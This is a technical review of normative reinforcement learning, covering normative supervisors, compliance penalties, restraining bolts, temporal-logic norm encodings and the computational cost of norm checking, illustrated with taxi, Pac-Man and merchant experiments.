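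The narrator requests a tree of these sentences for every fulfilled and unfulfilled obligation. The same answer sets also determine which actions the agent may take, so the trees describe the reasoning that actually filtered the actions rather than a separate system's reconstruction of it.

A full explanation has two parts, following a model of argument by the philosopher Ralph Johnson. The first gives the reasons for each action: the facts about the world, the facts that follow from constitutive norms, the obligations and the number of violations. The second explains why the chosen action is preferable to the alternatives, using the trees and, if the narrator had to break a tie, the comparison of values.

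#### The taxi in the hurricane

Neufeld and van Berkel tested the narrator on a simulated taxi that has to deliver a passenger. If a hurricane develops, the taxi has to get to a safe place and keep heading towards one until it arrives. A shelter counts as safe, and so does the taxi's home unless there is a risk of flooding. In the example, the passenger asks the taxi to go east to a hotel, but it goes west to the shelter, and the passenger demands an explanation.

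West, east and north all lead to the same number of violations. Going west takes the taxi closer to safety but away from the destination, while going east or north does the opposite. According to the explanation, safety ranks above duty, so the taxi should go west.

This tie exists only because Neufeld and van Berkel removed a norm for the demonstration. Their full norm base permits the taxi to stay away from the destination during an emergency. With that permission in force, going west violates only the duty to be in a safe place, whereas going east also violates the duty to head towards one. The narrator would choose west by counting, and the comparison of values would not take place. (The printed rule for this comparison also seems to contain a slip. It says that an action opposes safety if it leaves the taxi outside a safe place, which is true of all three actions. The printed output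 instead requires a rule about heading towards safety.)

They also ran a trained taxi for 100 episodes with and without the narrator, using the full norm base:

| | Without narrator | With narrator |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers delivered | 98% | 55% |
| Violations per episode: not in a safe place | 10.01 | 7.98 |
| Violations per episode: not heading towards safety | 6.97 | 0.00 |
| Violations per episode: not at the destination | 2.66 | 6.24 |
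| Violations per episode: not heading towards the destination | 0.39 | 0.00 |

The narrator eliminated violations of the two contrary-to-duty norms, which an agent can obey in a single step. Some violations of the other two norms are unavoidable while the taxi is on its way. Total violations fell from about 20 to 14 per episode, but violations of the duty to be at the destination more than doubled, presumably because passengers spent longer in the taxi.

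Part of the drop in deliveries is justified, because under the norms a taxi should not continue its route in a hurricane. Neufeld and van Berkel explain that the taxi sometimes waited in a safe place until the episode ran out of time. The figures do not separate justified waiting from time lost because the policy had not learned to plan around the norms.

#### What the explanations leave out

The narrator improves on violation reports by letting a user ask about any state and action, not only about deadlocks, and by comparing the action with the alternatives in ordinary language. But the evidence that people find these explanations understandable is one worked example. Neufeld and van Berkel report no user tests, and their domain has only a handful of norms. The printed extracts also contain internal names such as "atSafety", which a passenger would have to interpret.

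The explanations also cover only part of the agent's decision. If two actions break no norms, the policy chooses between them by their learned values, which the trees don't include. A user who asks why the taxi took one permitted street instead of another would learn only that the norms allowed both.

This gap widens if the agent has learned to consider future violations. Such an agent may break a norm now because obeying it would lead to more violations later, and an explanation based on the current state would make this look like a mistake. Neufeld and van Berkel plan to explain such cases by comparing the expected violations of different courses of action over time.

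## Turning verdicts into training signals

A normative supervisor corrects an agent that learned its task without the norms. If the agent instead receives the verdicts during training, it can learn to take the norms into account when planning and avoid normative deadlocks. It can then act without a supervisor, or the designer can use both methods.

### A second reward for compliance

A designer who wants to train an agent with penalties has to decide which actions to penalise and by how much. Norm-guided reinforcement learning, which Neufeld introduced in 2022, leaves the choice of actions to the prover. During training, the agent receives its usual reward for the task and a separate reward for compliance:

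R(s, a) = p if action a breaks a norm in state s, and 0 otherwise

The penalty p is a fixed negative number, such as −1. The 2022 version uses the explicit-prohibition test, so the agent receives the penalty when SPINdle derives that the action is forbidden.

The agent learns two values for each action, one for expected task reward and one for expected penalties. A policy is maximally compliant if no other policy has a lower expected total penalty, with later penalties counting for less. The aim is to find the maximally compliant policy with the highest expected task reward.

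Neufeld tests two ways of combining the values:

- **Ranking:** The agent keeps only the actions with the best compliance value and takes the one among them with the best task value.
- **Weighted sum:** The agent multiplies the compliance value by a weight w, adds the task value, and takes the action with the highest total.

For the weighted sum, Neufeld relies on a theorem by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues that some weight is large enough to put compliance first.

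The size of the penalty makes no difference to which policies are maximally compliant. Let nₜ be 1 if step t breaks a norm and 0 otherwise. For every policy, the expected total of penalties is then

V = E[ Σₜ γᵗ · p · nₜ ] = p · E[ Σₜ γᵗ · nₜ ]

Since p is negative, V is highest when the expectation on the right is lowest, and that expectation does not depend on p.

The proof requires a constant penalty and considers compliance on its own. In the weighted sum, doubling p has the same effect as doubling w, so a designer using this method still has to find a large enough weight.

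### Pac-Man under a duty of benevolence

In the first experiment, Pac-Man plays on a board of 5 by 3 cells with one ghost, one power pellet and eleven food pellets. Winning earns 500 points, losing costs 500, and eating the scared ghost earns 200. The norm base imposes the duty of benevolence, which rules out eating the ghost. Neufeld trained the agents for 9,000 games and tested them in 1,000:

| Trained on | Supervisor during the test | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten in 1,000 games |
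|---|---|---|---|---|
| task only | no | 68.5% | 442 | 851 |
| task and norms | no | 82.0% | 434 | 142 |
| task only | yes | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| task and norms | yes | 86.3% | 448 | 1 |

Ranking and the weighted sum led to the same policy, so the rows for "task and norms" cover both. Combining training and supervision worked best. The supervisor prevented almost all the remaining violations, and it did far less damage to a policy that had already learned to plan around the norms.

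Without a supervisor, the norm-trained agents still ate 142 ghosts. The same agents ate only one under supervision, so most of these violations were avoidable and the learned policy was not maximally compliant. The theorem describes the best possible policies, but it does not guarantee that a given amount of training will find one.

When Neufeld added an explicit permission to eat the ghost and retrained the agents, they played exactly like the agent that had no norms. This confirms that their earlier restraint came from the norm base.

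The second experiment uses a larger maze with two ghosts. A table of values for every state would be too large here, so the agent estimates each value as a weighted sum of features, such as how many ghosts are within one step. After 300 training games, the results over 1,000 test games were:

| Trained on | Supervisor during the test | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten in 1,000 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
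| task only | no | 90.8% | 1,546 | 1,669 |
| task and norms | no | 91.9% | 1,228 | 34 |
| task only | yes | 91.1% | 1,216 | 43 |
| task and norms | yes | 90.4% | 1,204 | 21 |

Neufeld concludes that training is more effective than supervision here, presumably because the agent learns to avoid being trapped between two scared ghosts. But the difference between 34 and 43 ghosts could easily be due to chance. There is stronger evidence that combining the two is better than supervision alone.

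These figures are for the weighted sum. Under ranking, Pac-Man stayed in its starting position, where it could not violate any norm. An agent that always puts compliance first will do nothing if every useful action risks a violation and inaction does not.

Results from the larger maze also show that an agent can learn only norms that its features can express. Neufeld permitted Pac-Man to eat blue ghosts but not orange ones. The original features did not distinguish the colours, so the norm-trained agent continued to avoid both. With a separate feature for each colour, it ate 813 blue ghosts and 20 orange ones in 1,000 games. A supervised agent with the original features ate 831 blue ghosts and no orange ones, because the supervisor does not depend on the agent's features.

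### Why the merchant fights

A fixed penalty fails on contrary-to-duty norms. In 2024, Neufeld trained the pacifist merchant with such a penalty, using the violation-based definition. The merchant learned the correct route, through the first dangerous area and around the second, but when the bandits attacked, it fought instead of unloading its goods.

The merchant violates the ban on being in danger whatever it does, so fighting and unloading receive the same penalty and have the same compliance value. The task value then breaks the tie in favour of fighting, because the merchant keeps its goods.

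Larger penalties for worse violations would separate the two actions. Neufeld decided against them because the designer would again have to find suitable weights, whose effects are hard to predict in a complex norm base. The repair uses the number of violations to break ties instead. In each state, the agent chooses its action in three steps:

1. Keep the actions with the best compliance value.
2. Of these, keep the actions with the fewest violations in the current state.
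3. Of these, take the action with the best task value.

Fighting breaks two norms and unloading breaks one, so step 2 removes fighting. The merchant trained this way unloads in the first area and avoids the second, as it should. The repair needs no extra calls to the prover, because the output that determines the penalty also contains the number of violations.

On a second map, the merchant must either enter a dangerous area it could avoid or take a route that later forces it through two others. It enters the avoidable area and unloads there. A supervisor that looks only at the next action would have kept the merchant out, causing more violations later. This is why the compliance value comes before the current number of violations in the list above. Each result is a single path on a small map, so the results show that the method can produce the intended behaviour, but not how reliably it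 does so.

The results also depend on the rule that every move must bring the merchant closer to the market. If a merchant that put compliance first could stay at home without breaking a norm, it would never leave, like the Pac-Man that did not move.

Priorities between norms create another problem, which Neufeld raised in 2022. Suppose a parent speeds to take a dying child to hospital. In DDL, the duty to speed defeats the speed limit, so speeding carries no penalty. This seems right if the parent did not cause the emergency. But an agent that causes a conflict between norms also escapes the penalty, so it has no reason to avoid such conflicts. Neufeld leaves open how to distinguish the two cases.

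Training also removes the explanations that a supervisor can provide, because the agent acts on learned numbers that contain no information about individual norms. Neufeld therefore suggests adding a reporting module. Whenever the agent takes an action that violates at least one norm, the module would run the supervisor again and save a report on the alternatives.

### What the training minimises

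Neufeld proves that the repaired policy minimises the expected non-compliance count and describes this as minimising the expected number of violations. The two are not the same, because the measure counts non-compliant steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, this produces the wrong ranking in cases such as the following:

| Behaviour | Violations | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| one step with five violations, then compliance | 5 | 1 |
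| two consecutive steps with one violation each, then compliance | 2 | 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 |

The agent prefers the first option, although it involves more than twice as many violations. Breaking ties by the number of violations does not help, because the tie-break applies only to actions with equal compliance values.

Discounting can also change the order. One violation now carries a penalty of 1, whereas two violations seven and eight steps later carry a total penalty of 0.48 + 0.43 = 0.91, so the agent would avoid the single violation and accept the two later ones. Whether the merchant enters a dangerous area early therefore depends on the discount factor and on how far away the later areas are.

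The tie-breaking step is fragile because it requires compliance values to be exactly equal. They are equal in the merchant's game because fighting and unloading both end the attack and leave the merchant in the same place, so the same violations follow. In an environment with chance events, the agent estimates these values from different samples, and two estimates will rarely match. The number of violations would then hardly ever affect the choice, unless the designer treated nearly equal values as ties.

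A penalty equal to the number of violations would solve most of these problems. The penalty would be 2 for fighting and 1 for unloading, and training would minimise the discounted number of violations, as claimed. This graded penalty would treat all violations as equally serious, as the tie-breaking step already does. The proof about the size of the penalty would still hold, since multiplying all the penalties by the same number would not change which policies are best. However, later violations would still count for less, and the number of violations would still depend on how the designer encodes the norms.

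### Norms as temporal formulas

SPINdle checks one state at a time, so none of this training covers deadlines. Safe reinforcement learning already has tools that learn policies from formulas of linear temporal logic (LTL). *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni, 2022) investigates how far these tools can handle norms.

They first prove that an LTL formula cannot represent an obligation itself. Suppose formula A represents an obligation and is true of exactly the traces that comply with it. Then ¬A represents the absence of the obligation, which is a permission. No trace can violate a permission, so every trace complies with it, and ¬A is true of every trace. A trace that complies with the obligation therefore satisfies both A and ¬A, which is impossible. The argument assumes that truth and compliance also match for ¬A.

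However, LTL can describe the traces that contain no violations. For the obligation O(p|q), the formula is □(q → p). Neufeld and colleagues generate such formulas automatically from norms in DDL:

1. For each combination of state labels, run SPINdle and record the combination as "bad" if it violates a norm.
2. For each bad combination, add a formula saying that the agent is never in such a state.
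3. Repeat the check for each action. If an action makes a bad state compliant, make it mandatory there, and if it makes a compliant state non-compliant, forbid it.

The number of combinations doubles with each label, but the procedure only has to run once, before training. SPINdle resolves exceptions and constitutive norms during the procedure, so the resulting formulas don't have to represent them.

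The formula printed for step 2 is too strict because it lists only the labels that are true in a bad state. For example, the ban on fences has an exception for cottages by the sea, so a bad state has a fence and no sea. Because the formula lists only the fence, it also excludes the permitted fence by the sea. Adding the false labels to the formula would solve this.

A more basic problem is that the tools label only states, so the formulas have to describe an action as a change of labels. Extracting wood, for example, becomes a change from "at a tree" to "at wood". If wood is already lying in the next cell, walking there produces the same change, so a ban on extracting wood also stops the merchant from walking into that cell.

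Contrary-to-duty norms are the main obstacle. If the formula requires full compliance, a contrary-to-duty norm has no effect, because the agent must never enter the situation where it applies. Neufeld and colleagues also define weak compliance, under which an agent may violate a norm if it fulfils the corresponding contrary-to-duty obligation. In most cases, the original norm then has no effect. In the gentle murder case, for example, the norms would permit Smith to kill Jones gently.

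Both versions fail on the pacifist merchant:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| full compliance | The merchant cannot leave home, because every route leads through danger. |
| weak compliance | The merchant crosses both dangerous areas and unloads in each. |
| normative supervisor | The merchant unloads in the first area and avoids the second. |

LTL does better on the "environmentally friendly" norm base, which forbids the merchant from picking up wood unless it has none. The best path under the formula matches the path under the supervisor. On both, the merchant still cuts down trees and leaves the wood behind, because it earns a reward for extraction. A second version of the norm base prevents this by also counting cutting down a tree as deforestation.

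Neufeld and colleagues manually selected the best paths under the formulas because the tool they wanted to use was not ready. The case studies therefore test what the formulas allow, but not whether an agent can learn it.

### Restraining bolts

Full and weak compliance fail because each combines all the norms into one formula that a trace either satisfies or does not. A restraining bolt instead uses several formulas, each with its own reward. Giuseppe De Giacomo and colleagues introduced the technique for safety constraints in 2019 and named it after the device that keeps droids obedient in Star Wars. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan adapted it to norms in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (2024).

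The technique uses LTL on finite traces. A program translates each formula into an automaton, which has a few internal states and rules for moving between them as the agent acts. The automaton reaches a final state when the trace so far satisfies the formula. Its current state becomes part of what the agent observes, so the agent can learn to act differently when a duty is pending.

#### Penalties instead of rewards

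In the original technique, the agent receives a reward whenever a formula is true. This is a problem for conditional norms, because "if q, then p" is also true when q is false. The agent earns the reward at every step where the norm does not apply, so it has a reason to prolong the game. Neufeld and colleagues report that their agents got stuck in cycles for this reason.

They illustrate the problem with a merchant who starts in a dangerous area and may collect ore but not wood. Extracting either resource earns 50 points, and delivering it earns another 100. The merchant receives a reward r for every compliant step. With a discount factor of 0.9:

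- r must exceed 103, or it pays to take the wood.
- r must be below 60, or it pays to stay in the dangerous area and keep trying to escape until the game ends.

No reward meets both conditions if the merchant loses only one step's reward by taking the wood, as the calculation assumes. But under the usual meaning of □, a formula that forbids taking wood stays false after the first violation, so the merchant would lose the reward for every later step too. The lower limit would then be about 22, and any reward between 22 and 60 would work. The example shows that rewarding compliance encourages delay, but not that the designer cannot prevent the delay.

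Neufeld and colleagues solve the problem by reversing the formulas so that each one describes a violation. The agent receives a penalty when a formula becomes true. This follows Alan Ross Anderson's 1958 idea that a norm links its violation to a sanction. In the example, any penalty above 103 makes the merchant leave the wood, and the penalty has no upper limit because the merchant no longer gets a reward for waiting.

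The violation formulas for the different kinds of obligation are as follows, where q triggers the obligation, p is what it requires and d is the deadline:

| Obligation | Violation formula |
|---|---|
| punctual | ◊( q ∧ ¬p ) |
| maintenance | ◊( q ∧ (¬d U ¬p) ) |
| achievement | ◊( q ∧ (¬p U d) ) |

Consider a merchant who must reach the market before sunset after being at home. Its automaton works like this:

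1. It starts in a waiting state and moves to a pending state when the merchant is at home.
2. If the merchant reaches the market first, it returns to the waiting state.
3. If the sun sets first, it reaches the final state and the merchant receives the penalty.

If the merchant arrives in the same state in which the sun sets, the arrival is a violation under the formula but on time under DeoTEL's definition of an achievement obligation.

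The formulas need one correction to handle repeated violations. Once a violation has happened, it stays true that it happened, so the automaton would remain in its final state and penalise the merchant at every later step. A merchant that had crossed one dangerous area would then have no reason to avoid the next. Neufeld and colleagues therefore reset the automaton after each penalty. It returns to its initial state for punctual and achievement obligations, and to its previous state for maintenance obligations, since those continue after a violation.

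A permission works as a reward that cancels a penalty. For example, the merchant loses 100 points for extracting wood but gets them back if it wasn't already carrying any. The two amounts have to match, because a larger reward would give the merchant a net gain for using its permission, and a smaller one would leave part of the penalty in place.

#### Three merchants

Neufeld and colleagues trained a merchant under each of three norm bases for 5,000 games:

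| Norm base | Penalties | Learned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| pacifist | 5 for being in danger; 120 for not unloading during an attack | unloads in the first area and avoids the second |
| environmentally friendly | 100 for extracting wood, cancelled if it has none | extracts wood once |
| early | 50 for not reaching the market before sunset | takes a shorter, less profitable route and arrives in time |

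These cases cover a contrary-to-duty obligation, a permission and a deadline. No prover runs during training, because each automaton is a small table. But the designer has to do some of the work that SPINdle did before. Neufeld and colleagues consider only regulative norms, so they write the pacifist's second norm directly as an obligation to unload and leave out the constitutive norm about negotiating. Obligations with alternatives are still easy to write. If singing also counts as negotiating, the violation formula becomes "the merchant neither unloads nor sings".

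The penalties are a weakness. Neufeld and colleagues found them by trial and error, and the size of a penalty matters because the agent adds it to its task rewards. The penalty of 5 for being in danger is small compared with the 100 points a merchant can earn for delivering a resource. It probably works only because a merchant that enters the second area also has to give up its goods there or lose 120 points. If a designer removed the duty to unload, the merchant might start crossing dangerous areas again, even though the ban on them had not changed.

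### One objective per norm

*Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025) replaced the trial and error with an algorithm. The agent uses multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL) to learn a separate value for each norm and one for its task, then adds them up with a weight for each norm.

A policy now counts as maximally compliant only if it minimises the expected number of violations of each norm, with later violations counting for less. Each norm has its own count, so a step that breaks five norms adds to five counts. This removes the earlier method's mismatch between non-compliant steps and violations, but the effect of discounting remains.

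Such a policy exists if every state offers at least one action that is optimal for all the norms. This condition holds for the pacifist merchant even in a normative deadlock. During the attack, no action can prevent the merchant from violating the norm against being in danger, so unloading is optimal for both norms because it fulfils the other one. The condition fails for the self-driving car that reaches the private road by a one-way street, because entering the private road and reversing each break a different norm.

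For such dilemmas, the designer ranks the norms, and the algorithm looks for weights that enforce the ranking. It builds on convex hull value iteration, which computes the best achievable values for all possible weights at once. Neufeld and colleagues then select weights large enough that no gain on a less important norm, or on the task, outweighs a violation of a more important one.

With separate values, one can also suspend a norm by setting its weight to zero, without retraining the agent. But the resulting policy may not be the best one for the remaining norms. If the agent learned each value separately, each was calculated as if the agent would afterwards do whatever is best for that norm alone. Their sum can therefore overestimate what the agent can achieve when it has to follow several norms at once.

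A strict ranking of norms can also make an agent useless. *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) points out that in many environments the agent can never rule out violating the most important norm. It will then choose any action that makes this violation even slightly less likely, ignoring all the other norms and its task. Pac-Man staying still under the 2022 ranking method is an example with only one norm.

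They propose a looser preference that lets a large improvement on a less important norm outweigh a marginal deterioration on a more important one. This means every norm can be traded off again, which strict rankings avoid, but it allows the agent to act under uncertainty.

The 2026 method also combines restraining bolts with neural networks, because tables of values become too large in complex environments. The 2025 algorithm for finding weights does not work at this scale. Instead, the designer defines a measure of policy quality, and a search program tries different penalties to find ones that lead to a good policy. Neufeld and colleagues report that this improves performance overall in a Pac-Man maze with 55 food pellets and two ghosts. Because the search relies on samples, it cannot guarantee that no better policy exists.

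### Checking and changing a finished policy

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024), in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, work on the policy directly instead of adding penalties. They use a new deontic logic, expected act utilitarian logic, to check an agent's obligations before deployment. The logic follows John Horty's tradition, in which an agent ought to bring about p if all its best available actions guarantee p. In the new logic, the best actions are those with the highest expected utility.

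Obligations in this logic follow from the model of the agent and its environment, whereas a norm base states them as rules. If the merchant's utility depends only on its goods, and only fighting saves them, the merchant ought to fight. The first of two algorithms is a model checker that determines whether the agent has the obligations the designer intended. If it does not, the designer learns that the agent's incentives conflict with those obligations. The second algorithm modifies an existing policy until it meets the intended obligations.

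Shea-Blymyer and Abbas argue that working with logical formulas makes the trade-offs more transparent than changing rewards does. They demonstrate the algorithms on small grid worlds and finite models that approximate neural network policies.

Model checking needs an explicit model of the environment, including the probabilities of each action's outcomes, whereas norm-guided training and restraining bolts need no such model because the agent learns from experience. The logic also suits some norms better than others. For example, a driver ought to stop at a red light even if driving on has the higher expected utility. To derive this duty, the designer would need a utility function under which stopping is always best, and finding one poses the same problem as choosing the right penalties.

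## How the cost of checking grows

The time needed to check an agent depends on how long each query takes, how many queries the checker makes, and how many states or steps the verdict has to cover. A fast prover can still be too slow if an agent calls it millions of times during training, and checking every state may take too long if there are too many states, even when each check is fast.

The theoretical results concern a single query. They describe how time or memory grows with the size of the norm base in the worst case, for norms without variables:

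| Norms written in | Complexity | Growth in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| DDL | linear | twice the norms take twice the time |
| DELX programs without "or" in rule heads | NP-complete | known methods can take exponential time |
| DELX programs with "or" in rule heads | Σ₂ᴾ-complete, one level above NP | even checking one candidate answer can take exponential time |
| the tight splittable part of DeoTEL | PSPACE-complete | memory grows moderately, but time can be exponential |
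| all of DeoTEL | EXPSPACE-complete | memory can grow exponentially too |

### One query in defeasible deontic logic

The algorithm in *Propositional Defeasible Logic has Linear Complexity* simplifies a theory until nothing more follows:

1. When it proves a literal, it deletes that literal from the conditions of every rule.
2. When it refutes a literal, it deletes every rule that has the literal as a condition.
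3. A rule with no conditions left is an argument for its conclusion. If no remaining rule concludes a literal, the algorithm refutes it.

The algorithm deletes each occurrence of a literal at most once, so the total work is proportional to the length of the theory. *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (2012) extends the method to obligations and permissions, and Neufeld cites the paper for the claim that DDL takes linear time.

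Suppose bandits attack the merchant and the merchant fights. The facts "at_danger" and "attacked" satisfy both conditions of the norm about negotiating, so the algorithm removes those conditions and negotiating is obligatory. Since the merchant is not unloading, the algorithm deletes the rule that unloading counts as negotiating. No other rule can establish that the merchant negotiated, so the algorithm refutes that it did and the checker records a violation.

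The method cannot handle circular rules. Suppose the norm base also contains rules that negotiating counts as making peace and that making peace counts as negotiating. If the merchant fights, the algorithm can neither prove nor refute that it negotiated, because each rule depends on the other. The definition of a violation requires a refutation, so the checker misses the violation. An answer set solver avoids this problem because it leaves out statements supported only by a circle of rules.

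Even when checking takes linear time, the theory itself can be long. Neufeld's non-concurrence rules limit the agent to one action at a time and include one rule for every ordered pair of actions, which makes 56 rules for 8 actions and 9,900 for 100. Only the rules for the chosen action can apply, so a designer could instead enter "not taken" as a fact for each of the other actions.

### One query in answer set programming

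Cabalar and colleagues show that deciding whether a deontic logic program without "or" in its rule heads has an answer set is NP-complete. A solver can check a proposed answer set quickly by applying the rules of the reduct, but no known method always finds one quickly. Thirty independent yes-or-no choices give about a billion candidates. A checker that reports a violation only if every answer set contains one has to show that no answer set is free of violations, which is just as hard in the worst case.

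Many compliance checks take far less work than the worst case. The merchant's program contains no choices, so the solver only applies each rule once, much as the DDL prover does. Hard cases arise when default negation creates alternatives, as in "p if not q" together with "q if not p", or when the same program also plans the agent's actions.

An "or" in a rule head can make it hard to check even a single candidate. If the head is "phone or email", applying the reduct does not determine which of the two follows. The solver must then check that no smaller set of statements also satisfies the rules, and there may be exponentially many smaller sets. A designer can often avoid the "or" by introducing a new atom, such as "notify" for the doctor's duty. A planner can choose actions with a rule whose head is in curly brackets, which does not raise the complexity.

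Complex formulas must first be translated into rules. Cabalar and colleagues note that this can take exponential space if the translation multiplies out every "and" and "or". For example, a norm that offers 20 alternatives, each consisting of two duties, becomes 2²⁰ rules, or about a million, when multiplied out. If the translation introduces a new atom for each alternative, it needs only a few rules per alternative.

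### One query about norms over time

DeoTEL, the temporal extension of DELX, is much harder to check in general. It builds on temporal equilibrium logic, whose complexity earlier work had placed between PSPACE and EXPSPACE. Bozzelli and Pearce (2015), in *On the complexity of Temporal Equilibrium Logic*, proved that this logic is EXPSPACE-complete. Soldà and colleagues show that DeoTEL is also EXPSPACE-complete.

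Checking is hard partly because the logic can express problems such as conformant planning, in which a sequence of actions must reach the goal even though the agent does not know the initial state. For example, a hospital robot that must deliver medicine without knowing which doors are locked needs a plan that works for every combination of locked doors.

This result concerns whether there is a trace, of any length, that satisfies the norms. Checking a recorded trace is easier because its length is fixed. The solver can copy the rules for each step and treat the copies as an ordinary ASP program, so a log of 100 steps needs about 100 copies.

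#### Which limits reduce the cost

For questions about all possible traces, Soldà and colleagues identify a part of DeoTEL that is only PSPACE-complete. A norm base has to meet three conditions:

- **It is splittable.** Rules about the first state may refer only to that state. All other rules must draw conclusions about the next state, from conditions in the current or next state. Nothing in the present can then depend on the future, so a solver can build the answer set one state at a time.
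- **It has no "or" in rule heads.**
- **It is tight.** No statement may support itself through a circle of rules, leaving aside conditions with default negation.

A rule that applies within every state needs two versions. For example, the norm that someone who is breaking quarantine must not report being in quarantine becomes:

- O(quarantine) ∧ ¬quarantine → F(report)
- □( ○O(quarantine) ∧ ○¬quarantine → ○F(report) )

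The first line covers the initial state and the second covers all later ones.

If a program is tight, a solver can replace "if" with "if and only if" in its rules. In this example, reporting is forbidden in a state exactly when the person ought to be in quarantine and is not, assuming no other rule forbids reporting. This turns the whole program into a moderately sized formula of linear temporal logic (LTL), which existing LTL tools can solve. The replacement fails for circular rules. If p holds exactly when q holds, both can be true without any reason for either. Excluding such cases requires extra formulas, and the encoding may no longer be of moderate size.

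According to Soldà and colleagues, the restricted language still covers all the examples in their paper, including the quarantine norms, as well as classical planning problems in which actions have deontic preconditions and the goals are temporal norms. It excludes rules that look ahead, such as "if the loan will be unpaid next month, the bank must set money aside now", and rules stating that an event will happen at some unspecified later time. A designer can still ask whether such an event is guaranteed, because the result applies to checking whether a norm base in the restricted language guarantees any given DeoTEL formula.

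A temporal version of deolingo would need some care to stay within these limits. In the translation that Cabalar and Moar give, one rule derives a violated obligation from an obligation and the failure to meet it, and another derives the obligation from the violation. The ordinary solver handles this circularity without difficulty, but because of it the program is not tight.

### Replacing variables with all their instances

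The results so far assume norms without variables. A solver usually removes variables by grounding, which replaces each rule with a copy for every combination of objects it could apply to. With 100 cars and 50 junctions, a traffic rule about two cars and a junction has up to 100 × 100 × 50 = 500,000 copies. If the rule mentions a third car, the maximum rises to 50 million.

Adding objects increases the size of the ground program moderately, while adding variables to a rule increases it exponentially. *Automated Hybrid Grounding Using Structural and Data-Driven Heuristics* (2025) describes this "grounding bottleneck" as a key obstacle to using ASP in industry. The same problem affects DDL. *Rethinking Defeasible Reasoning* (2020) presents a variant of defeasible logic for large data sets, in which reasoning takes linear time without variables but exponential time with them. A linear-time prover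 can therefore be slow on a short norm base with variables, because its running time is linear in the number of rule instances.

Real grounders do better than these figures suggest, since they leave out many instances that cannot matter. Two recent methods go further:

- **Body-decoupled grounding** splits a rule into its individual statements and grounds them separately. The size then depends on how many objects a single statement relates, not on how many variables the whole rule contains. However, the method ignores the facts of the particular case, which ordinary grounding uses to leave out instances. *Automated Hybrid Grounding Using Structural and Data-Driven Heuristics* therefore proposes an algorithm that decides which parts of a program to ground in which way.
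- **Diminution** grounds the program with only a selected subset of the objects. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Diminution*, report that on five benchmarks it reduced grounding time by up to 70% on average and the size of the grounded files by up to 85%.

Leaving out objects is riskier for a checker than for a program that needs just one solution. If the selection omits a pedestrian, the checker cannot report that the car failed to stop for them. The designer would have to show that the omitted objects cannot affect the verdict. Adam and Eiter's emergency planner relies on a similar assumption when it considers only cells near the agent.

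### Computing the verdicts in advance

A normative supervisor that uses the violation-based definition needs one query for each available action in each state. During training, an agent also needs a verdict for every step of every episode (one complete game). Many of these queries are identical because the prover receives only the state labels, the action and the norms, so two states with the same labels always lead to the same verdicts.

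Neufeld's normative filter uses this fact to replace the prover with a table:

1. List the state labels that occur in the norm base and ignore all others.
2. Form every combination of these labels being true or false.
3. For each combination and each action, run SPINdle once and count the violations.
4. Store the counts. During training or supervision, look up the count for the current labels and action.

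Ignoring irrelevant labels greatly reduces the number of combinations to check. The merchant's game has 38 labels, which have about 275 billion combinations. The pacifist norm base contains only two of these labels, "at_danger" and "attacked", so four combinations remain.

Neufeld measured the training times with the supervisor and with the filter, which took 484 ms to build:

| Episodes | Supervisor | Filter | Filter, including construction |
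|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 732.62 ms | 3.34 ms | 487.34 ms |
| 3,000 | 4,541.65 ms | 20.85 ms | 504.85 ms |

The filter reduces training time by about 99.5%, excluding construction. With construction included, the reduction is about a third at 500 episodes and 89% at 3,000. Construction takes 484 ms and the filter saves about 1.46 ms per episode, so the time saved exceeds the construction time after 484 / 1.46 ≈ 330 episodes.

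These times are hard to reconcile. With four combinations of labels, the filter needs only a few dozen prover runs, so 484 ms means roughly 10 ms per run. But the supervisor supposedly completed whole games, with a prover run at every step, in 1.5 ms each. The filter's time would amount to less than 7 microseconds per game. Start-up time could explain part of the discrepancy, or the training times may really be in seconds, although Neufeld's text also gives the difference in milliseconds. If they are in seconds, the filter would save more time than it takes to compute within the first game. A million episodes with the supervisor would take about 25 minutes if the times are in milliseconds and 17 days if they are in seconds. The relative saving during training is the same either way.

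#### When the table becomes too large

Each additional relevant label doubles the size of the table. For an agent with 8 actions, the number of prover runs is 8 × 2ⁿ, where n is the number of relevant labels:

| Relevant labels | Prover runs | Time at 1 ms per run |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 | 0.03 seconds |
| 10 | 8,192 | 8 seconds |
| 20 | 8.4 million | 2.3 hours |
| 30 | 8.6 billion | 99 days |

A norm base for road traffic could easily need more than 30 labels. The runs are independent, so several computers can share them, but doubling the number of computers only makes up for one more label.

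However, most combinations of labels never occur. Suppose the labels for the small Pac-Man board record positions, as in "pacman_2_3". With 15 cells, one ghost and the label "scared", there are 31 labels and more than two billion combinations. But Pac-Man and the ghost are each in exactly one cell, so at most 15 × 15 × 2 = 450 combinations can occur. Neufeld mentions removing combinations that no state has, but leaves this step out of the algorithm for simplicity. Removing them requires knowing which combinations are possible, and the supervisor needs a fallback in case a removed one does occur.

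The checker can run the prover when the agent first meets a combination of labels and an action, save the result, and look it up whenever that combination returns. The prover therefore runs at most once for each combination the agent meets. The designer needs no model of the environment to predict which combinations will occur, but a new combination during operation still causes a delay.

Stored answers help little if almost every state has a new combination of positions. An agent and two ghosts on a board of 150 cells can be arranged in about 3.4 million ways. Broader labels, such as "a scared ghost is in range to the north", would reduce this to a few dozen combinations. But ordinary code would then decide whether a ghost is in range, and the prover would no longer check that part of the reasoning.

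The table also lacks some advantages of the supervisor. It stores only the number of violations, so explaining a verdict requires another prover run or a table that stores the violated norms. If a norm changes, the designer has to rebuild at least the affected entries. Norms that depend on the past need labels for the history, and each label can double the size of the table again.

### Covering many steps and states

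The number of possibilities grows exponentially with the number of steps considered. An agent with 8 actions has 8⁶ = 262,144 possible sequences of six actions. If each action can have three outcomes, there are 24⁶, or about 191 million, possible courses of events. A solver can exclude many of them at once, but unpredictable environments still require a lot of computation, as the frogs did for Adam and Eiter's planner.

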